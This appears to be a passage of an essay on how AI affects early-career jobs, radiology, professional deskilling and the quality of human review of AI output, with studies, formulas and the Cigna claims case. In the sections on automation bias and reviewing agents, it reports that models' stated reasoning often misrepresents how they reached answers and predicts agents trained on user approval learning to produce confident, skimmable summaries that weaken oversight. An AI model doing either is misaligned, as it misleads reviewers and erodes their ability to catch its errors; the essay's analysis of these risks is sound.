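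Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others, which is evidence against AI as the cause. Work within firms did change. About 85% of users put the time they saved into other tasks, much as *O-Ring Automation* assumes. At workplaces with active AI initiatives, about 17% of users reported entirely new tasks, including checking AI output.

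This design could miss an effect of AI if employers that have not adopted it also hire less because they expect to adopt it, since adopters and non-adopters would then look alike. Early adopters may also differ from other firms in ways that do not appear in any register. The Danish data end in December 2024, before most of the progress in AI agents.

By contrast, a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025), summarised by AI World, found that junior hiring slowed sharply at AI-adopting firms from early 2023 while senior employment kept growing. They used résumés and vacancies covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements capture who uses the tools. The two findings may still be compatible, because a firm that recruits AI integrators has probably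 gone much further in adopting AI than one that encourages its staff to try a chatbot.

Using French data from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people fell more in occupations exposed to AI, while total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

The newest American evidence concerns the graduates of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, suggest that 2026 may be the first year firms used AI widely enough for an effect to appear. They compared unemployment in June, July and August with the same months in earlier years and found no significant rise, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who can't get a job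 as a research analyst and takes one in a shop counts as employed.

### Junior lawyers, residents and teachers

The headline figure of 19% covers few people in the licensed professions. American lawyers usually finish law school at 25 or later and doctors finish medical school at about 26, so nearly all of them are too old for the 22-to-25 group. For ages 26 to 30, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a gap of 5 to 7 points, and only the higher figure is clearly different from zero. Their exposure measure also places lawyers among the less exposed of the occupations that people can do from home, but it draws on ratings from the GPT-4 period and is probably out of date for lawyers.

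The Danish registers provide some direct evidence about law. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on legal professionals' earnings or hours by the end of 2024, and no change in the hiring of early-career staff at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Paralegals are in theory more vulnerable than trainee lawyers, because no rule reserves any work for them and much of what they do is document handling. Law firms' billing may have delayed the change for both groups, since a firm that bills by the hour loses revenue when AI does a trainee's research, while one that charges a fixed fee keeps the saving.

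*Largest Match Day on record* (Garvey, 2026) reports that American hospitals offered a record 44,344 residency positions in 2026, 2.6% more than in 2025. A residency is the salaried training that follows medical school. This growth is weak evidence about whether AI has reduced hospitals' need for residents. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays for much of residency training, and accreditation bodies decide which programmes may run, so the total changes slowly and for reasons other than hospitals' need for residents.

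Funding and pupil numbers also determine most teaching posts. The Danish study found no significant effect for teachers, but collective agreements set most of their pay, so their earnings would be slow to react. The effect on teaching assistants is harder to judge because American school districts spent much of their federal pandemic relief on extra staff and had to commit the last of it by September 2024. Anyone who ignored the budget could easily mistake a fall in assistants' posts after that date for an effect of AI.

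### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most.

Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose 9% in 2025 to $571,000. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. *Match Day 2026* (Radiology Business, 2026) reports that training programmes offered 1,478 positions in diagnostic and interventional radiology in 2026, 5% more than the year before, although fewer people applied.

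Much of the rise in radiologists' pay reflects inflation. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a slightly older average of $520,000, 48% above the 2015 figure. American consumer prices rose by about a third over those years, so the real increase is roughly 10%.

#### Demand and other tasks

Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, as the population aged, more Americans got health insurance and scans became quicker. Demand for scans also grew when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year, according to Works in Progress. No radiologists lost their jobs. The number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, partly because doctors order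 more scans when results arrive the next day instead of three days later.

A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on supervising examinations, advising colleagues, teaching and other tasks. One reader of the article objected, fairly, that the other 64% included meals and hands-on procedures that many radiologists never perform. Radiologists who mainly read scans probably spend well over half their time doing so.

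Hinton accepts both explanations. In Big Technology's June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he said that demand for health care is elastic, so cheaper readings lead to more scans. He had also generalised from a former student who became a radiologist specifically to read scans and avoid people. But he still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones.

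#### Rules that require a human reading

Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices, sets a much higher bar for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Works in Progress reports that many malpractice insurers now cover only readings that a physician has reviewed. One insurer sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

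Ben West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, argues that legal, billing and liability barriers make radiology a bad guide to the rest of the economy. West sampled ten AI radiology products and found none that a patient could legally use without a professional. Only one had its own billing code, and a clinic could bill for it only in combination with human work. Workers have good job security, whatever AI can do, if customers may not legally replace them, competitors would still have to pay them, and replacing them would probably bring lawsuits. Most call centre staff and copywriters have none of these protections.

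One commenter on West's post pointed out that patients were never going to buy scan readings directly, so the realistic threat is a hospital that sends its images to an AI company. West replied that the restriction concerns licences, so it would also bind the hospital's unlicensed staff. The commenter also suggested that the law may forbid autonomous reading partly because the software has not been good enough, in which case the legal barrier could fall as the technology improves.

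West seems right about unprotected jobs. For jobs that a final-decision clause does protect, radiology is about the closest precedent, and it is less reassuring than the totals suggest. The payment rule explains why every scan still needs a radiologist, but not why there are more radiologists, because it sets no minimum time per scan. The number of scans grew faster than the number of radiologists, so each radiologist now reads more. Jeff Chang, an emergency radiologist who later founded an AI company, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, which on a ten-hour shift is three or four minutes each. If the number of scans had stayed flat, the same rule would have let hospitals manage with fewer radiologists, as in the staffing example.

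### The missing junior loop

Even forecasts that turn out to be wrong can reduce the supply of experts. A physician writing in The New Republic knew at least a few students who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's, and the United States later had a severe shortage of radiologists.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a longer-lasting problem. In their model, the scarce resource is human capacity to verify what machines produce. People acquire that capacity by doing routine, checkable work for years. A trainee who has searched for a thousand precedents, for example, develops a sense of when one doesn't fit. If AI takes over the routine work, the next generation never learns to verify. They call this the "missing junior loop". They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experienced professionals turn their judgement into training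 data and so help build their replacements. Both are results of a theoretical model, not measurements, but the fall in junior hiring is what one would expect to see as this problem begins.

The size of the problem depends on how many reviewers services will need. For example, the service with 100,000 cases a year went from 52 juniors and ten seniors to about six seniors and no juniors. If a senior works for 30 years, the service has to replace one about every five years, and if training takes five years, it needs one trainee at a time. The 52 junior salaries it saves would easily cover one trainee.

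But the 52 juniors covered the cost of their training by doing useful work, while the single trainee only costs the firm money. Once qualified, the trainee can also leave for a competitor that trained nobody. Every firm would rather hire a senior who is already trained, but if all firms do this, the profession runs out of seniors about a generation later.

Medicine is better protected against this than law because public money pays for much of the training and nobody may practise without it. Italy requires aspiring lawyers to complete an 18-month traineeship, so there will always be some trainees, but they can spend that time forwarding AI drafts.

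### Losing a skill and never learning it

Experienced professionals could also lose skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect polyps during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the system was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling. It cautions that patients were not randomly assigned,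 so the second group may have had fewer adenomas, and that a seasonal change or some other trend could have contributed.

A larger trial found no such effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* covers 5,013 examinations by seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had the system and 39.5% while they used it. After it was removed, the rate was 36.3%, not significantly different from the original rate. Experienced doctors did not improve with AI, and neither group did measurably worse after the AI period. The trial measured polyps rather than adenomas, so it does not exactly replicate the Polish study, but it makes it seem less likely that the Polish result holds generally. With only 13 doctors, the trial could also have missed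 a modest loss of skill.

Some evidence suggests that AI can teach. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI and doctors who learned without it. Those who trained with AI had better quality measures in the examinations they later performed. The study was retrospective and included six doctors. Catalini and colleagues qualify their own warning by suggesting that AI-generated practice cases could shorten the time to mastery, and that a trainee might see more rare conditions in a month of simulation than in years on a ward.

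Simulator training probably works best where the right answer eventually becomes known. A biopsy settles whether a growth was an adenoma, so a simulator can mark the trainee right or wrong. Nobody finds out whether a different ground of appeal would have won a case, so a trainee lawyer who practises against an AI's opinion of the best argument may learn to agree with the AI.

For some time, the clauses can rely on skills that professionals already have. A lawyer who was 35 when ChatGPT appeared learned to practise law without it and could be signing briefs into the 2050s, if they don't lose the skill through disuse. New entrants will test the clauses much earlier. Radiology training takes five or six years, so doctors who started in 2025 will begin signing reports on their own in about 2030, having trained with AI throughout. Their ability to disagree with it competently will depend on what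 their hospitals had them practise.

The Italian decree of 2026 requires professionals to take courses on AI, but these don't necessarily maintain their ability to work without it. Neither Article 7 of Italy's law nor Medicare's payment rule requires any unaided practice. A hospital that had its radiologists read one scan in twenty without AI would lose only about 5% of the time that AI saves, and it would find out whether they can still read scans unaided.

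## How review turns into a formality

A radiologist who can still read scans without AI also needs the chance to do so on the case in front of them. Employers can take that chance away without breaking any rule, mostly by how they organise the reviewer's work.

### One case at a review desk

Suppose a health insurer uses AI to draft decisions on whether to pay for treatment, and the law requires a doctor to approve every refusal. A request comes in for an MRI scan of a patient's spine, with 40 pages of medical records. The AI reads them and recommends refusal because the patient hasn't tried physiotherapy. The doctor's screen shows the recommendation, a one-paragraph summary, a link to the records, and buttons to approve or change the decision. The doctor handles 30 cases an hour, which leaves two minutes for this one.

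The patient has in fact had six weeks of physiotherapy, according to a letter on page 31 that the summary omits. The same system wrote both the summary and the recommendation, so they agree, and the doctor could study the screen carefully without finding the mistake. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes the same problem in policing. A supervisor may rely on a summary of an incident report to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety, even though the summary looks like a minor convenience.

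The doctor could open the records, but reading forty pages might take ten minutes, the time for five cases. A doctor who finds the letter must also know whether six weeks of that kind of physiotherapy is enough, and an eye specialist might not. Finally, the doctor may have the legal power to change the recommendation but may have to write a justification, get a second signature and explain a high rate of changes at the end of the month, whereas approving takes one click.

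Debby Day, a former medical director at the American insurer Cigna, said she kept catching errors in files that nurses had prepared, including the wrong name, body part and disease (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). One nurse had listed the mother as the patient instead of the newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day said her bosses told her to work faster and put her on a performance improvement plan. Nurses prepared these files, but a reviewer of AI drafts could face the same incentives.

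In the MRI case, the insurer's system would store the doctor's name, the time and the word "approved", just as it would if the doctor had read all forty pages and agreed. Recording the reviewer's confidence may not help either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainee radiologists reading mammograms kept their rating after seeing the AI's output and changed only how confident they were, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

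### Evidence on automation bias

A reviewer with enough time and information may still accept a wrong answer because a machine proposed it. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation. The best-known medical experiment dates from 2023, so its technology is outdated, but it measured how people react to a wrong suggestion, not how good the AI was.

In that experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

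| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the harm somewhat. They compare images that had right suggestions with images that had wrong ones, so part of the gap may be the help readers got from the right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the system was simulated, so the study measured responses to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use. Still, very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong, which is hard to explain if they were judging each image independently.

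A newer experiment found that experience gave more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. Warning people that a system is unreliable may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice after such a warning.

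Language models might strengthen automation bias because they write fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Researchers have started running trials. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received a model's risk estimate and its interpretation of the breast image. The study counted a trainee's answer as automation bias whenever it matched a wrong suggestion. This measure needs a comparison with unaided readings, since a trainee might have made the same mistake alone.

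Relins and Birks cite experiments outside medicine, with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. They also cite non-medical research showing that a model's stated reasoning often does not reflect how it reached its answer. If so, a reviewer who checks a recommendation by reading the model's explanation learns little about whether the recommendation is right.

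#### Reviewing AI agents

AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, give the reviewer much more to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention. They cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

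Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Companies may train or evaluate agents on whether users approve their work. A tired user approves confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent gets better at producing them, and later reviewers have even less reason to look closely. The loop is a prediction, made in a position paper that brings together other people's research.

One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a long plan that is already under way. That seems right for agents that work fast and whose actions are hard to undo. But an agent that spends an hour on a draft and then stops leaves the reviewer in much the same position as a lawyer checking a trainee's draft.

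### Why people miss rare errors

If the AI gets 5% of cases wrong, a reviewer who handles 30 cases an hour comes across 1.5 errors an hour. If it gets 0.1% wrong, the reviewer comes across one error in about 33 hours, most of a working week.

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 laboratory study of visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when 1% of images did. Searchers who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting a target.

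Needing stronger evidence when errors are rare is partly rational. Suppose the doctor at the insurer notices an odd phrase that is ten times as likely to appear in a wrong draft as in a right one. If 5% of drafts are wrong, the phrase raises the chance of an error to about 34%, and opening the records is clearly worthwhile. If 0.1% of drafts are wrong, the same phrase raises it to only about 1%. A sensible doctor with two minutes per case would usually move on and so miss some of the few real errors.

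Patients may still be much better off with the more accurate AI, even if the reviewer misses a larger share of its errors. A full-time reviewer who works 1,600 hours a year sees 48,000 cases. If the AI is wrong in 5% of them, it makes 2,400 errors, and a reviewer who misses a fifth lets 480 through. If it is wrong in 0.1%, it makes 48 errors, and a reviewer who misses a third lets 16 through, so 97% fewer wrong decisions reach patients.

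Experiments on reviewers tend to hide the prevalence effect because researchers include unusually many errors or cases of disease in order to have enough to count. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), which examined how high cancer prevalence and AI support affect radiologists, used one cancer case for every healthy one. In ordinary screening, only a few women in a thousand have cancer. Real reviewers therefore have less reason to stay alert than the people in most studies.

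Employers can plant errors so that reviewers encounter them more often. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to check whether a reviewer is still paying attention. If an insurer inserted one faulty draft in every 50 cases, the doctor would meet a planted error about every 100 minutes, however good the AI had become. This would take about 2% of the doctor's time, and the insurer would learn what share of errors the doctor catches. But as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results for other purposes.

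### When review costs more than it catches

An employer that is free to choose will pay for a reviewer as long as the errors the reviewer catches would have cost more than the reviewer does:

N × p × c × L ≥ w

N is the number of cases the reviewer handles in an hour, p is the share of AI outputs that contain an error, and c is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects. L is the employer's average loss from an error that gets through, and w is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time. The formula leaves out correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, which reduce the value of review.

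Suppose a reviewer costs €60 an hour, handles 30 cases an hour and catches 80% of the errors. At a 5% error rate, the reviewer catches 1.2 errors an hour, so the review pays for itself if each error caught saves the employer at least €50. At a 0.1% error rate, each would have to save at least €2,500. If the reviewer also becomes less alert and catches only half of the errors, the figure rises to €4,000.

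L covers only the employer's own losses. Suppose an error costs a patient €20,000, but only one patient in twenty recovers that sum from the employer, so L is €1,000. At the 0.1% error rate, an hour of review that catches 80% of errors prevents about €480 of harm to patients but saves the employer only €24. The employer would rather not pay €60 for that hour, even though it prevents eight times as much harm. Liability rules can narrow this gap by raising L.

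Under a final-decision clause, an employer can't remove the reviewer but can usually shorten the review. Suppose a second minute of review costs €1 per case and raises the share of errors caught from 60% to 80%. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the second minute is worth paying for when an error costs the employer more than €100. If it is wrong in 0.1% of cases, an error has to cost more than €5,000. So as the AI improves, employers have a reason to cut the second minute long before they would want to end review. When the whole review costs more than it saves, the cheapest way to comply is to make it as short as the rule allows.

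#### The reviewer's own effort

Reviewers also weigh effort against benefit. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, models a recruiter who gets a signal from an AI about whether a candidate is good, and can either follow it or make the effort to find out for certain. If avoiding that effort is worth 10% as much to the recruiter as a correct decision, the recruiter checks only when the AI's signal leaves more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A more precise AI gives clear signals more often, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates, and the errors among the unchecked ones can outweigh the benefit of the AI's better accuracy.

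Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, before today's models existed. Each judged 44 job applications in about an hour, or about 80 seconds each, for about $40 on average plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked with an AI that was right 85% of the time, some with one that was right 75% of the time, and others with a perfect AI or none. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. Those with the 85% AI spent less time on each application, followed its recommendation more often and judged the applications less accurately than those with the 75% AI.

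The loss of accuracy is the less certain part of this result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 74.4% of the time with the better AI, 75.4% with the worse one and 72.3% with none. Collins doubts that the difference between the two AI groups would replicate, partly because the descriptions recruiters read differed in several words as well as in the accuracy figures. Collins is more optimistic that the effect on time and effort would replicate. This effect bears most directly on assist-but-not-replace clauses, since they rely on the reviewer making an effort.

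### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-documented case of mass sign-off is Cigna's PXDX system, which uses no modern AI. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that PXDX checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the procedure. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a Cigna doctor. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing off refusals in batches of fifty, at about ten seconds per batch.

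Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, and the company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many they had handled.

Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor examining the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Having a doctor properly examine each claim would have cost more than that, so the savings depended on the review being a formality.

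For an insurer, L in the formula can be negative, because catching a wrongful refusal means paying the claim. A wrongful refusal costs the insurer money mainly when the patient appeals, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

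Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had built the system to speed up payment of routine claims, denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said no patient lost care, because the review came after treatment. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. Reviewing these items does not require opening the patient's medical records.

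Patients sued in a federal court in California, arguing in part that state law requires licensed doctors, not computers, to decide whether care is medically necessary. The case could therefore test whether a batch signature satisfies a final-decision clause. In March 2025 the judge dismissed half of the original plaintiffs and the main claim, which was for the unpaid benefits, but allowed two claims to proceed, one for breach of the duty to act in members' interests and one under California's unfair competition law.

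The court has not yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, proposes that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October to represent all affected patients and that the last brief on that question be due in March 2027. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) reports that a separate case over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information.

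### Whether review and time savings conflict

Companies and governments mostly adopt AI to save time. In September 2026, Cigna announced a $3 billion productivity programme that includes AI and aims to make employees more efficient (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI*). Relins and Birks argue that with general-purpose AI, an organisation cannot have both the promised savings and real human review.

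With older, narrow AI systems, the tool and the person using it have clearly separate tasks. A facial recognition tool, for example, gives a police officer the probability that two images show the same person. The officer doesn't check the calculation, but adds information the tool lacks, such as the fact that the suspect was in another city. Research has usually established how often such a tool is wrong.

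General-purpose AI writes the analysis that the officer would have written. Relins and Birks say that to find an error in it, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out. If the reviewer already knows it, the AI's work was redundant, and if not, the reviewer has to do the work again. AI therefore saves work only if the reviewer checks less thoroughly.

This is convincing for the patient with the MRI request, because the doctor can detect the missing letter only by reading the records, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to save. But the argument applies only when checking an answer takes about as long as producing it, and many answers are much quicker to check. Finding the two prime factors of a large number takes much longer than checking them by multiplying. After an AI has searched thousands of judgments for a precedent, a lawyer can confirm in a minute that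 it exists and supports the sentence that cites it. People can also recognise a good argument they would not have thought of themselves.

The time saved depends on how much longer a person takes to produce an output than to check it properly. If a proper check of the Milan brief required reading the whole file and took twelve hours instead of three, the lawyer would still save eighteen of the thirty hours. That is a large saving, though smaller than the software company advertised.

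Quick checks can also miss what matters. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study of programming tasks chosen because automatic tests could mark the results. Code that passed the tests was often still unfit for use. Omissions are particularly hard to catch. The Milan lawyer can check every citation in the brief, but nothing in it points to a ground of appeal the AI overlooked. An employer that wants to keep most of the savings could have people check the easy parts of every output and redo a random sample of cases from scratch. The sample would show how often the AI leaves something out, but it would not protect clients whose cases were not sampled.

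Reviewers also have to stay good enough to check. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, models the share of cases that people must work through themselves, instead of merely approving, to keep their skill from declining:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the share of cases in which the AI fails, γ is how fast unused skill fades, and φ is how much people learn from a failure. As π falls, h rises towards 100%, so a more reliable AI requires more human practice. With Bauer's rough estimates, software developers would have to work through 75% of cases and radiologists 92%, which would eliminate most of the savings.

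Those shares are so high because the model assumes people learn only from cases in which the AI fails. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided and then compares the result with the AI's, or with a biopsy, presumably learns something even when the AI is right. If so, the necessary share could be much lower and would not have to rise as the AI improved.

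## Whether a human reviewer improves the result

An employer has a good reason to keep reviewers in practice only if their review improves the results. Researchers have tested many times, mostly in medicine, whether a professional working with AI does better than either alone, and the combination often does not. Defenders of assist-but-not-replace clauses usually assume that it does, because a doctor knows things about the patient that the software doesn't, and the software notices things that a tired doctor misses.

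### What overrides have to achieve

An override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject what the AI proposed. Overrides improve accuracy only if they correct more errors than they create.

When a decision has only two possible answers, a reviewer improves accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are right. Suppose the insurer's AI proposes 1,000 refusals and 50 are wrong because the patient needs the treatment, so the AI is 95% accurate. The doctor overrides 80 refusals, which corrects 30 errors but also approves 50 treatments that patients don't need. That leaves 70 wrong decisions, 20 from the AI and 50 from the doctor. Accuracy falls to 93% even though the doctor caught 60% of the AI's errors, because only 30 of the 80 overrides were right.

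Now suppose a newer AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 refusals. A doctor who still catches 60% of them corrects six, so accuracy falls if the doctor wrongly overrides more than six of the 990 correct refusals, or 0.6%. With the older AI, the limit was 30 of 950, or 3.2%, about five times as high. If the doctor keeps wrongly overriding correct refusals at the old rate of 5.3%, about 52 become errors, and accuracy falls from 99% to 94.4%.

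In general, review improves accuracy when

c × p > f × (1 − p)

As before, p is the AI's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, while f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. For the reviewer to reduce errors overall, c must be more than 19 times as large as f when p is 5%, more than 99 times when p is 1%, and more than 999 times when p is 0.1%.

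A reviewer can satisfy this condition by overriding the AI only when the evidence is overwhelming. But then the review changes very little, and at most it can correct the few errors the AI still makes. Agreement rates between doctors and AI, such as those from Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals, don't show whether review helps, because they leave out who was right when the two disagreed.

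### Experiments with older systems

Before 2025, the broadest evidence came from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as final-decision clauses require. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

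People working with the AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Two experiments in the sample show this, both using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People who classified photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

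On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, people working with AI did slightly better than either did alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. This matters for lawyers because drafting a brief is closer to those tasks than to approving a refusal.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. For some cases the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI, an algorithm from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their average accuracy.

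The radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's estimates, which helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated it as independent evidence. For example, a radiologist who is moderately suspicious of a faint shadow may become more suspicious when the AI also rates it as moderately suspicious, even though both assessments are based on the same shadow.

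Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide the cases, and found that most should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. When they assumed that a missed diagnosis is very harmful, the best division involved radiologists in about half of the cases. A final-decision clause forbids this arrangement because it requires a doctor in every case. For this algorithm and these readers, the clause would have taken more of the radiologists' time and made diagnoses less accurate.

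### Doctors and language models

The trials that drew most attention to the problem used GPT-4, now an old model. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to diagnose up to six difficult written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with ordinary reference tools 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested neither explanation.

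Physicians did better in a trial on choosing treatment and follow-up. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 92 physicians and found that those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it. Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. The scoring did not penalize wrong answers, so part of the gain may come from longer answers.

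*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a customised GPT-4 designed to work better with doctors. It gave a diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's and listed where the two disagreed. The 70 doctors improved considerably, but the AI alone still scored highest, though not by a statistically significant margin. Some doctors answered first and then checked their answers against the AI's. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. However, the AI was less independent than intended, because its analysis seemed to drift towards what the doctor had written.

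| Trial | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis, 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment and follow-up, 2023–24 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis, 2024–25 | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |

Each trial used its own scoring, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. Everett and colleagues' paper gives 90% for the AI alone in its summary but 87% in its results section.

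#### Newer models

In April 2026, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, with 101 American physicians. They report the results in an extended version of their 2025 paper, *First, do NOHARM*. Each physician wrote plans for six cases that general doctors had referred to specialists, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The physicians did better with AI, but still scored below the best models working alone.

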